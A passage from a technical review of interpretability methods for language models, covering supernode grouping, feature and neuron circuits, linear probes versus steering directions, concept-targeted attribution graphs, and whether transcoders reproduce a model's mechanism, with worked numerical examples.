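These rates count the best result for each pair from a search over combinations of supernodes and amplification strengths. The random and high-influence features had a similar search, so the large differences are still good evidence that the grouping picks out features that matter. But some of the amplified groups, such as "say Austin", push the answer directly, so redirecting the model to Austin doesn't show that every group corresponds to one concept. The automatic supernodes for Dallas redirected the answer from 40 of the 49 other states, while those from a human-labelled graph redirected it from 38 using only 21 features.

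Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group units by what they do on a set of prompts. For each unit, the system calculates how much each prompt token contributes to its activation and how much the unit contributes to each of the top logits. It then compares two units on both lists, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The overall similarity is

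2pq / (p + q)

where p is the similarity of the inputs and q that of the outputs, with negative values set to zero. Two units with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 get a score of 0.45. If q is −0.5, the score is zero, however similar the inputs are. This keeps units with opposite effects apart. In a test on questions about state capitals, fewer than 0.2% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% for standard clustering methods.

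Language models then write a description of each group, and a second step checks how well the description predicts the group's behaviour. For eight groups in the capitals task, predictions from human and machine descriptions were about equally accurate for inputs, with average correlations of about 0.78 and 0.77, but the machine descriptions did better for output effects (0.81 against 0.65). Some of this advantage is expected, because the system generates several descriptions and keeps the highest-scoring one.

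ADAG makes grouping faster and easier to repeat, but a researcher still chooses the number of groups. The silhouette score, which measures how clearly groups are separated on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. Scores this low suggest that the units don't fall into clearly separate clusters, so the boundary between two supernodes may depend largely on the method. A defender of supernodes can accept this and treat each one as a summary for one purpose, which can be useful and testable without matching a unit in the model.

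### What a feature detects and what it does

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. They may also look at the tokens it directly promotes and at its neighbours in the graph. These clues are harder to interpret for features in the middle layers. The activating texts can also be misleading, as they were for several of Haiku's addition features.

Hoang and colleagues examined how consistently a feature that activates on a given set of texts affects the model's output. They used three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

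1. Take a text on which the feature is active, replace the residual stream at one position with the SAE's reconstruction, and record the logits.
2. Remove the feature from the reconstruction and record the logits again.
3. Subtract the first set of logits from the second. The result is a vector with one number for each token in the vocabulary.
4. Repeat this on up to 64 texts and compare the directions of the vectors.

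Suppose removing a feature lowers only the logit of "France", by 2 on one text and by 3 on another. The two vectors of logit changes point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1. Removing a feature that helps the model copy an earlier word could instead lower only "apple" by 2 on one text and only "car" by 2 on another. The cosine similarity is then 0, although the feature does the same job both times.

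Hoang and colleagues call the first kind of feature value-like and the second pointer-like. They looked for value-like features in a task about the countries of cities, and for pointer-like ones in tasks that involve copying, applying made-up rules or translating words. They chose pointer-like features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. On a task in which certain trigger words determine the answer, removing nine of these pointer-like features from one of the SAEs reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that were similarly active left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

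Even so, hardly any features had one consistent effect. In the value-like group, 10,632 features had usable results on at least eight texts, and only 25 of them changed the logits in a single direction across texts. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% had effects with some structure in a small number of dimensions. The method could classify 80 of the 239 pointer-like cases. The effects were diffuse in 74 of these and had a single direction in only three.

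Many features did not fit any category, and Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to those features. They also studied only SAEs, not transcoders, and only one layer of one model. The problem could be worse for transcoders, because their features may detect one thing and write another.

This result is less of a problem for attribution graphs than for anyone who takes a label from one set of texts and uses it to predict what the feature will do on a new prompt. A feature always writes in the same direction, and the variation arises in later layers. A graph traces part of that later computation separately for each prompt, so the feature's final effect can differ between prompts. For a copying feature, "copies the word that came next last time" may be an accurate label even though no list of promoted tokens would reveal it.

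Labels can also fail because they rely on text that is too close to the active token. In their work on ADAG, Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained the activations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect predictions at later positions. More than half of the time, the neuron in the first MLP layer that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position than the one where the model made its prediction. Inspecting the highlighted word and the tokens promoted at that position would miss such effects, but ADAG measures them with attribution.

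### Whether neurons would do as well

Researchers use learned features because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues compared their dictionaries of learned features with the model's neurons, after setting neurons below an activation threshold to zero. The dictionaries did much better on every metric.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, applying the same kind of gradient-based tracing to neurons. How strongly a neuron activates may not reflect how much it matters to the answer. They report that, with two changes to earlier methods, neuron circuits can be as small and as faithful as circuits built from SAE features.

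Arora and colleagues first redefine neurons as the values just before the MLP layer's last matrix multiplication (by W₂), where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the layer's final output, which are no more special than those of the residual stream. Changing the definition alone made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, although they still needed somewhat more units than SAE circuits.

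The second change is a better way to find the important neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on a contrasting prompt to its value on the original, and averages the gradients along the way. This can be noisy and takes many backward passes, so Arora and colleagues instead use RelP, which needs only one. RelP multiplies the difference between the two activations by a gradient calculated with attention patterns, normalisation denominators and the nonlinear part of each neuron held constant.

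RelP also has to adjust for multiplication, since many recent MLP layers multiply two values together. If the values are 2 and 3, their product is 6. The gradient for the first value is 3, so its contribution is 2 × 3 = 6, and the second value's contribution is 3 × 2 = 6. These add up to 12, twice the actual product, so RelP halves the gradients, which gives 3 + 3 = 6.

To test their circuits, they used sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". If m is the difference between the two logits, the faithfulness of a circuit is

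(m with only the circuit intact − m with no unit intact) / (m of the full model − m with no unit intact)

where every unit that isn't intact has its average value. If the three values of m are 3.65, 0.5 and 4, the faithfulness is 3.15 / 3.5 = 0.9. This measures only how well the circuit preserves the output, so it is a weaker property than mechanistic faithfulness. Arora and colleagues also checked that the preference disappears when they set the circuit itself to its average values. About 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests. Since they ran the tests on the original model, the approximations in RelP could not inflate the scores.

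They then traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit contained 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had used a CLT to find similar steps in a different model. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Across 50 such questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

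Neurons have the advantage of needing no dictionary, so there is no reconstruction error and no concept can be missing because the dictionary failed to learn it. But a small circuit of neurons can still be hard to interpret. One of the neurons in the "Dallas" group has a description that mainly concerns Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The researchers also selected the 23 neurons by hand, which requires the same kind of judgement as building supernodes. A narrow task can also make a polysemantic neuron look simpler than it is, because 50 questions about state capitals may bring out only one meaning of a neuron that has five.

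Transcoders didn't consistently beat neurons on replacement scores either. This weakens one defense of features, which is that the main tests compare neurons with SAEs while attribution graphs use transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues expect neuron graphs to yield useful insights, but they prefer CLTs because features are easier to interpret and the paths through the graph are shorter.

Researchers dispute the evidence that training makes features more meaningful. Hoang and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs with encoders and decoders frozen at random values performed about as well as fully trained ones at editing facts and detecting concepts. If an untrained SAE can do this well, a trained SAE's success on the same tests is weak evidence that it has found the model's concepts. Arora and colleagues ask that new dictionary methods include a comparison with neurons. For attribution graphs,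 the most informative comparison would be to trace the same varied prompts through CLT features and through neurons, then measure how accurately people can predict what each feature or neuron does on prompts they haven't seen.

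## When a concept's direction does not match any feature

A researcher can look for a concept in a language model without a dictionary, by searching the residual stream for a direction that separates texts containing the concept from texts that don't. They can then check whether any feature in a dictionary points the same way. If none does, the dictionary may have missed the concept, but a mismatch can also occur when the model stores the concept as a single direction and the dictionary has a perfect feature for it. This is because the direction from which a concept is easiest to read can differ from the one along which the model writes it.

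### Three ways to find a concept direction

A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations. Each text gives an activation vector h, often taken at its last token, and a label y, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the vector w that minimises the average of

−y · log σ(w · h) − (1 − y) · log(1 − σ(w · h))

where σ turns any number into a probability. The expression is small when the probe gives a high probability to texts with the concept and a low one to the rest. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software library for steering, defines probes this way, with an added term that keeps w from growing too large.

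A probe that works on new texts is evidence that a linear function can read the concept from the activations, but not that the model itself does. *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, a set of lecture slides by Jin and Harrasse, puts this as "Decodable ≠ used ≠ real". The slides add that in a space with many dimensions, a linear function can easily separate even random labels. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a probe trained on 2,000 texts could fit almost any labels, and only its accuracy on other texts is informative.

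The second method needs no training. It subtracts the mean activation of the texts without the concept from the mean activation of those with it:

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

Researchers also call the result a contrastive direction. It is evidence that the activations vary with the concept, but it also includes any other differences between the two sets of texts. If the true statements in a sample are longer than the false ones, Δμ contains length as well as truth. When no suitable contrast texts exist, *From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025) sets μ₀ to zero, so the direction also contains whatever is common to texts in general.

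With the third method, researchers choose a direction for its effect when they add it to the activations. One version is MELBO, which *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes as a search for the vector of length 1 that changes a later layer's activations the most. The search uses no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what the direction does. A direction of this kind is evidence that a push along it changes behaviour, though the model may never make such a push itself.

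### Reading a concept and writing it

Suppose a model writes a concept with strength c along (1, 0), and an unrelated variable with strength n lies along (0.8, 0.6). Apart from some noise, the residual stream is

x = c · (1, 0) + n · (0.8, 0.6)

The dot product of x with (1, 0), the direction the model writes for the concept, is c + 0.8n, which is a poor measure of the concept if n varies a lot. With c = 1 and n = 5 it is 5, but with c = 0 and n = 10 it is 8, although the concept is absent. The direction (0.6, −0.8) measures the concept much better because it is at right angles to (0.8, 0.6), so its dot product with x is 0.6c whatever the value of n. Yet its cosine similarity with (1, 0) is only 0.6.

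The best reader depends on how much n varies. Under simple statistical assumptions, it is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations among texts of the same class. Δμ points along (1, 0), provided that n has the same average with and without the concept. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the cosine similarity between the best reader and (1, 0) is 0.94 when n has variance 1, 0.70 when it has variance 9, and 0.61 when it has variance 99. The similarity approaches 0.6 as n's variance grows. The directions given by a probe and a mean difference can therefore differ this much even when both are computed correctly.

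A feature reads a concept with its encoder vector and writes it with a separate decoder vector. If the encoder vector is (1, −4/3), which is parallel to the probe's direction (0.6, −0.8), the feature's activation on x is exactly c. If the decoder vector is (1, 0), the feature writes the concept back as the model does. An SAE with this feature represents the concept perfectly. The probe has a similarity of 1 with the encoder vector but only 0.6 with the decoder vector, so someone who compared it with the decoder vector might report that the concept has no feature.

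A transcoder feature's decoder vector can be an even worse match, since the feature may write a different concept from the one it reads. A probe is best compared with the encoder vector of a feature that reads the same layer. A mean difference doesn't correspond to any single feature vector, because at any layer it combines what tokens, attention heads and many earlier features have written.

We can convert a reader into the direction it detects. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) do this in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, using a result by Haufe and colleagues that multiplying the best reader by the covariance matrix of the activations gives a vector parallel to Δμ. For example, when n has variance 99, the reader is (0.366, −0.475) before we scale it to length 1, and multiplying it by the covariance matrix gives (1, 0). In a real model the matrix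 has thousands of rows and columns, so researchers need many texts to estimate it well.

The difference also matters for steering. Adding (0.6, −0.8) to the residual stream is the same as adding 1.67 · (1, 0) and subtracting 1.33 · (0.8, 0.6). This addition strengthens the concept, but it also changes the unrelated variable by almost as much. Any later layer that reads that variable will be affected.

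To find out how far reading and steering diverge in practice, Sadeghi and Becker constructed a whole series of directions between the two extremes:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length 1

A small λ gives a direction close to the best reader, and a very large one gives the mean difference. They tried 13 values of λ, plus the mean difference, on versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Steering harder increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared steering effects at a fixed side effect, defined as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences.

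For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best reader in every model was a poor match for the best steering direction, which lay closer to the mean difference. This ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The best readers scored a text with the concept higher than a text without it in 96% to 98% of pairs, compared with only 60% to 89% for the mean difference. For truthfulness, however, the best reader had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when the same texts were used for reading and steering. Because the readers come from a formula, a probe trained in the usual way may behave somewhat differently.

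### Five explanations and a test for each

The difference between reading and writing is one of at least five possible reasons why a concept direction matches no feature. Each leads to a prediction that researchers can test.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads the concept, while the decoder vector writes it | Compare the probe with encoder vectors, and its converted form with decoder vectors | One feature matches both times |
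| The dictionary splits the concept | Predict the concept from the activations of a few features | They predict it well together, and each is active on only some of the texts |
| The dictionary has no feature for the concept | Apply the probe to the dictionary's output and to its error separately | The concept is readable from the error but hardly from the output |
| The concept has several dimensions | Remove the probe's direction from the activations and train another probe | The second probe also works, and the two readings together follow a curve or surface |
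| The probe reads a correlate | Test it on texts where the concept and the correlate come apart | The probe follows the correlate |

When a concept is split across several features, the similarity between its direction and each feature falls quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose k narrow features together cover the concept, are equally common and equally strong, and have decoder vectors at right angles to one another. The mean difference then has a similarity of 1/√k with each of them. This is 0.5 for four features and 0.2 for 25, so none of them would stand out in a list of similar vectors, although together they account for the whole direction. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) makes the related point that two features can together switch on a later feature even when each has low similarity to it.

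Passing the concept direction through the SAE to see which features become active can mislead. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) examines why. An SAE describes every activation as a sum of features with strengths of zero or more, but a difference between two activations may need negative strengths. Suppose positive reviews activate a "praise" feature with decoder vector (1, 0), and negative reviews activate a "complaint" feature with decoder vector (0, 1). The mean difference is (1, −1). The SAE can't represent the −1, so it would show only "praise" and omit the half of the direction that is the absence of complaints. Running the SAE on the original texts and comparing each feature's average activation between the two groups avoids the problem.

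The test for whether a concept has several dimensions is the hardest to interpret, because a second probe may also succeed by detecting something correlated with the concept, or because the model stores the same concept twice. The curve is therefore the important part of the result. For the character counts in the previous section, neighbouring features would be active at neighbouring counts, whereas the parts of a split feature need not have any order.

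More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a probe for truthfulness might partly detect the topic of the text, while the dictionary splits the rest of what the probe detects among several narrow features.

### Tracing a concept instead of a token

An attribution graph can explain where a concept comes from even when no feature matches it. Suppose a harassment report quotes an abusive message and the model continues the report with the word "removed". A graph for "removed" may show little about how the model recognised the abuse, because the model can represent abuse without mentioning it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues therefore build graphs that trace a concept direction, a method they call concept-targeted attribution.

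The change to the method is small. The backward pass for an ordinary graph starts from a feature's encoder vector or a token's stored vector. Palit and colleagues start it from a concept direction θ instead, so that the target becomes the score

S = θ · x(ℓ)

at one layer and token position. The edge from a feature to the concept is then the dot product of θ with what the feature contributes to x(ℓ).

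The choice of θ can change both the size and the sign of an edge. In an earlier example, a layer-1 feature contributes (2, 2) to the residual stream that layer 3 reads. With the written direction (1, 0) as θ, its edge to the concept is 2. With the best reader (0.6, −0.8), the edge is −0.4, so the same feature seems to oppose the concept. Despite the title of their paper, Palit and colleagues trace the mean difference, scaled to length 1. They use a covariance-corrected version only to measure accuracy, so their accuracy figures are for a different direction from the one in their graphs.

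They applied the method to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using openly available CLTs. Each concept had 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts:

- for toxicity, abusive sentences and polite versions of the same sentences
- for sentiment, positive and negative film reviews
- for reasoning, questions that require combining several facts and questions that ask for one
- for truthfulness, true and false statements from three collections, one of them about cities

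Each concept was traced at the layer where the average score of its positive examples rises most steeply, provided accuracy there was near its peak. The most accurate layer was not chosen by default because it might only carry forward what earlier layers had computed. In Gemma, accuracy at the chosen layers was 90% for toxicity, 80% for sentiment, and 88% for both reasoning and truthfulness.

On 50 prompts per concept, they built one graph for the concept and one for the next token. They then ablated the features that appear only in the concept graph, only in the token graph, or in both. The table gives the average concept score in Gemma before and after each ablation, and the brackets give the percentage of prompts on which the most likely next token changed.

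| Concept (layer) | Original score | Without concept-only features | Without token-only features | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (22) | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment (21) | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning (15) | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness (14) | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

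Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" use distinct, causally separable circuits, but the table supports a weaker claim. Except for sentiment, removing the shared features changed the concept score more than removing the concept-only ones did, and it often changed the next token too. The separation between the other two groups also results partly from how the researchers chose them. A feature is missing from the pruned token graph because it has little influence on the token, so we would expect removing it to leave the token unchanged. The ablations usefully confirm that these features have little influence on the token, but they don't show that there are two independent systems.

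The token-only groups contained about 300 to 540 features, and the comparison didn't include a random group of the same size. Removing that many features might change the next token regardless of which ones were removed. Also, features in layers after the one where the concept is scored can't affect the score. In Llama, truthfulness is traced at layer 1, and the concept-only and shared groups together contain about 23 features, compared with about 359 in the token-only group. Many of those 359 are probably in later layers.

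The results for Llama are similar for toxicity and weaker elsewhere. The truthfulness direction had an accuracy of 55%, hardly better than guessing, and ablating its few features had no measurable effect on the score. For sentiment, the ablation moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. The score changed sign and its magnitude grew about fivefold, although Palit and colleagues describe this as a reduction in magnitude.

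### How far the traced features agree with the concept

The researchers also tested whether individual features could predict the concept score. For each of 100 prompts, they recorded which of the 100 most active features were present, then trained a linear model to predict how far the prompt's score was above or below the boundary between the two classes. If a feature represented the concept, its presence should predict the score well.

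This worked best for toxicity. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.66 at every layer and reached 0.86 at layer 10, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Most of the signal came from two features in the first layer, each present in about half of the prompts. One activates on insults about mental capacity, and the other on expletives and slurs. Toxicity therefore corresponds to a few features for words, none of which has to represent toxicity in general.

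Sentiment was much harder to predict. At the layer where Palit and colleagues traced it, the presence of features explained only 8% of the variation in the score. The feature with the largest weight was present in 87 of the 100 prompts and about equally active on positive and negative reviews. It is also the expletives-and-slurs feature from the toxicity analysis, but here the researchers interpret it as representing the style of film reviews. These different labels show how much a feature's label can depend on the texts being analyzed.

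For reasoning, presence never explained more than 14% of the variation. One feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and in none for simple recall, but it is active on comparisons such as "formal or casual", which the reasoning questions often contain. Truthfulness fell in between, with a peak correlation of 0.66. One of the features that signalled falsehood most clearly responds to the names of cities and countries, perhaps because many of the false statements are about cities.

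A weak prediction from features doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks the concept. The test records whether a feature is present but not how strongly it activates, as Palit and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the sentiment direction carries a continuous quantity that a list of features can't recover. But the score along that direction is a dot product, so the contributions from tokens, features, error nodes and constants add up to it exactly, just as they do for a feature's pre-activation. A large contribution from error nodes would suggest that a feature is missing, while a large combined contribution from many narrow features would suggest that the concept is split among them.

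The shape of a graph may also help predict how accurate the concept classifier is at a given layer. In Gemma, a machine-learning model given 35 measures of shape, such as density and how concentrated the influence is, predicted this accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a simple guess based on the layer's depth. However, the graphs of adjacent layers share most of their features from the early middle layers onwards, so the training data often included a layer similar to the one left out. In Llama, the correlation fell to 0.34 after correcting for differences between concepts, and its margin of error included zero.

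Concept-targeted attribution freezes attention patterns, as ordinary attribution graphs do. Su and colleagues instead trace concepts to attention heads. They calculate the cosine similarity between a concept direction and each head's output, average it over texts that contain the concept, and keep the highest-scoring heads. For French in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, they used the decoder vector of an SAE feature as the direction and found five heads, all in the later layers. Reversing the sign of these heads' outputs reduced the share of French answers to French questions from 85% to 2%. Cosine similarity does not depend on the size of the output, so a head with a very small output can still score highly. Showing that the heads matter therefore requires an intervention like this one.

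### How models respond to concept directions and features

If a concept direction and a feature don't match, one can ask which of them the model treats as special. The idea behind the test is that a model in superposition has to tolerate small disturbances, since every active concept also changes the readings of others slightly. Pushes in most directions should therefore have little effect at first, and pushes along directions the model uses should have an effect sooner. Apollo Research's *Interim research report* found support for both predictions when it took the difference between two real activations as the direction. (Apollo Research is an AI safety organisation.)

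Sensitivity alone is not conclusive, because a direction can be sensitive simply by overlapping with one that the model uses. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, the researchers therefore compared each direction with mixtures of directions:

1. Take two directions and rotate the residual stream towards the first, keeping its length constant.
2. Record the angle at which activations near the end of the model change by more than a set amount.
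3. Do the same for the second direction and for various mixtures of the two.
4. Express each threshold as a push of a along the first direction and b along the second, in units of the push that each direction needs by itself.
5. Find the exponent p for which aᵖ + bᵖ = 1 fits the results best.

If p is 2, the results lie on a circle, so a mixture takes effect at the same strength as a pure direction, and neither direction is special. If p is higher, mixtures need a stronger push. An equal mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as strong as a pure direction does, a factor that rises from 1 at p = 2 to 1.41 when p is infinite.

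The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, with pushes at layer 2. The average exponent was 2.42 for contrastive directions, which covered concepts such as gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. It was 2.28 for the 33 most active features of an SAE and 2.21 for MELBO directions. Three kinds of control had averages between 2.03 and 2.05. The most demanding control used differences between randomly paired activations, which resemble contrastive directions except that the pairs share no concept. Gradually rotating contrastive directions towards random ones lowered the exponent steadily to 2.

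The model thus gives some special treatment to both concept directions and dictionary features, so a mismatch between them doesn't mean that one is an artefact. The confidence intervals for their exponents overlap (2.29 to 2.62 for contrastive directions and 2.14 to 2.47 for features), and the effect is small. With an exponent of 2.42, an equal mixture needs a push about 6% larger than a pure direction does, and with 2.28, about 4% larger.

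The result for contrastive directions held in six models, but the researchers tested only the most active features from one SAE in one model. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* reports that an SAE's features had more influence on the output when the SAE was sparser, so another SAE could give a different result. The tolerance for small pushes may also have a cause other than superposition, such as a general robustness that models learn in training. When the researchers searched for directions with the highest possible exponent, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent alone doesn't show that the model uses a direction.

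### What a mismatch counts against

A low cosine similarity alone is not evidence against the dictionary or the probe, since both are perfect in the worked example and the similarity is 0.6. It becomes evidence against the dictionary if the concept can be read from the error but not from the features, and if removing the part of the error that carries the concept changes what the model does. Some of the attribution graph's explanation then lies in error nodes.

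If the probe tracks something correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself, the mismatch is evidence against the probe, and the dictionary may be partly right to have no matching feature. For example, the features found by Palit and colleagues suggest that a truthfulness direction might get much of its score from city names. If so, a dictionary with separate features for place names and news style would describe the model better than one with a single feature labelled "true".

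Whether a mismatch counts against the idea that concepts are directions depends on how strong the claim is. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong one, in which all or the vast majority are. No single failure to find a feature could refute the weak version. The strong version would be in doubt if many concepts passed the test for several dimensions. Splitting is compatible with both versions, since a model can have one direction for sentiment even if the dictionary covers it with 25 narrow features. Bushnaq's thought experiment is also compatible with both, since its animals and attributes all have real directions even though no single dictionary can represent both properly.

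A close match is also limited evidence, because researchers often train probes and dictionaries on similar text, so a probe and an encoder vector can agree by following the same correlate of the concept. One check is to ablate the concept direction and the matching feature in separate runs of the language model. If the two represent the same thing, the model's answers should change in the same way.

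## Whether the replacement model uses the same mechanism

Even if the "Texas" and "say Austin" features each match a concept that the language model uses, the arrow between them could be wrong. The arrow describes a step in the replacement model, and the language model might get from Texas to Austin in another way. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement model reaches its results by the same steps as the language model.

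### What counts as the same mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms. One algorithm might insert items into their places one at a time, while another splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. Both sort every list correctly, so two systems can agree on all outputs, and generalise perfectly to new data, without sharing a mechanism.

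Matching activations is a stricter requirement. If the two algorithms also had to hold the same contents in memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. Transcoders have a similar requirement, because each must reproduce an MLP layer's output with a single nonlinear step. Olah thinks this greatly limits how far they can diverge from the model. But a transcoder only has to match the layer on its training text, and it may combine the inputs differently from the layer's neurons. In an earlier example, a feature that depended on "Texas" but not on "capital" had no error on any text where the two always occurred together.

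Whether the replacement uses the same mechanism was less of a concern with SAEs. An SAE describes what an activation contains, so an accurate and readable description can be useful even if the model computes in other terms. A transcoder also implies a claim about how the layer computes its output, and that claim can be false. Olah distinguishes this problem from a lack of simplicity. A graph that divides a curved representation of character counts into dozens of features is tedious to read but can still be accurate.

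One replacement for an MLP layer can reconstruct the layer's output more accurately than another and still change the model's predictions more. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested this on Gemma 3 4B by keeping only the most active neurons of an MLP layer and passing their output through a trained linear map. This method reconstructed the MLP output much less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the linear map to preserve those probabilities as well as the MLP output.

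### A transcoder that memorises one input

To show that a transcoder can find the wrong mechanism, Olah uses a model whose mechanism is known. A single layer computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input with two neurons:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If xᵢ is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. No coordinate affects any other. In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with the tanh penalty recovers the two neurons for each coordinate almost exactly.

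Olah then adds one repeated input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which makes up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learns an extra feature of the form

p · ReLU(k p · x − b)

which activates on p and writes p. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The features for the first three coordinates also change, so that they stay inactive on p. The original layer gives p no special treatment, so the transcoder has memorised something that the model did not.

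A simplified version shows why training favours this. Consider only inputs that are zero or positive, and suppose the transcoder has four features for the first three coordinates:

- one computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes (1, 1, 1)
- one computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) and writes (1, 0, 0)
- one computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) and writes (0, 1, 0)
- one computes ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) and writes (0, 0, 1)

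On (1, 0, 0), only the second feature is active, and on (1, 1, 1), only the first is. Both outputs are correct. The original mechanism needs three active neurons for (1, 1, 1), so the transcoder's sparsity penalty is about 2λ lower every time p occurs. But on (1, 1, 0), all four features are inactive and the output is (0, 0, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). If such inputs are rare enough in the training data, the reduction in penalty outweighs the error.

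The transcoder forms a datapoint feature only when an input is repeated and there is a sparsity penalty. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determines whether the feature appears. Ordinary text also contains repeated passages, such as software licences. Language models probably memorise some of these too, and a datapoint feature for a passage the model has memorised would be faithful. But we can't tell from the feature's presence in a graph whether the language model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

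### Training a transcoder to respond like the layer

The simplified transcoder gives the right output on p but responds wrongly to small changes. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the original layer returns (0.9, 1, 1). The datapoint feature's activation falls to 0.9, so the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobian therefore differs between the two at p:

| | Effect of x₁, x₂, x₃ on y₁ | Effect on y₂ | Effect on y₃ |
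|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Transcoder | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

In the example, the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians add up to 6, because six entries differ by 1. Whole Jacobians would take a great deal of computation for a large model, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector v and compares the results. If each entry of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the squared difference between the results is 12 for two of the eight possible vectors and 4 for the other six, so the average is also 6.

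In the toy model, this extra loss removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted. A transcoder might still get around the loss by using features with large weights and very negative offsets. Such a feature can be barely active, and so add little to an L1 penalty, while having a large effect on the Jacobian. The tanh penalty discourages this because it comes closer to counting active features.

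A perfect Jacobian match may not be desirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the concept and nine small ones caused by interference from superposition. A transcoder that matched all ten would reproduce that interference too. Olah presents the note as preliminary and asks readers to place little confidence in its claims.

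### What cross-layer features gain and what they hide

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) have to describe each MLP layer separately. The features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write directly to much later layers, so the replacement model has more ways to depart from the original's sequence of steps.

Ameisen and colleagues accept this risk because a CLT can represent repeated amplification with one feature. Such amplification may be common. They cite Heimersheim and Turner's observation that the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially over the layers in several model families, so after normalisation, information written early would fade unless later layers amplified it. With PLTs, a researcher can't trace a chain of amplification back past a feature that is missing from the dictionary.

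The gain shows up in the average path length, which weights each path from a token to the output by its strength. In the small graph used earlier to explain influence, the token reaches the logit by a path with two edges and strength 1/4, and by another with three edges and strength 1/2. The average length is

(2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/2) / (1/4 + 1/2) ≈ 2.7

The CLT's shorter average on the capital cities prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" (2.3 against 3.7), may come from removing repetition, leaving out real steps, or both. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce one another. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the reinforcement also occurs in the language model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

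Both graphs describe replacement models, so a disagreement between them doesn't establish which is right. But they lead to different predictions about what happens when Denmark is suppressed in a middle layer of the language model. If Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other, Copenhagen should weaken in the layers after it. If layer 1 had already determined everything that later layers add about Copenhagen, suppressing Denmark should make no difference.

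### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

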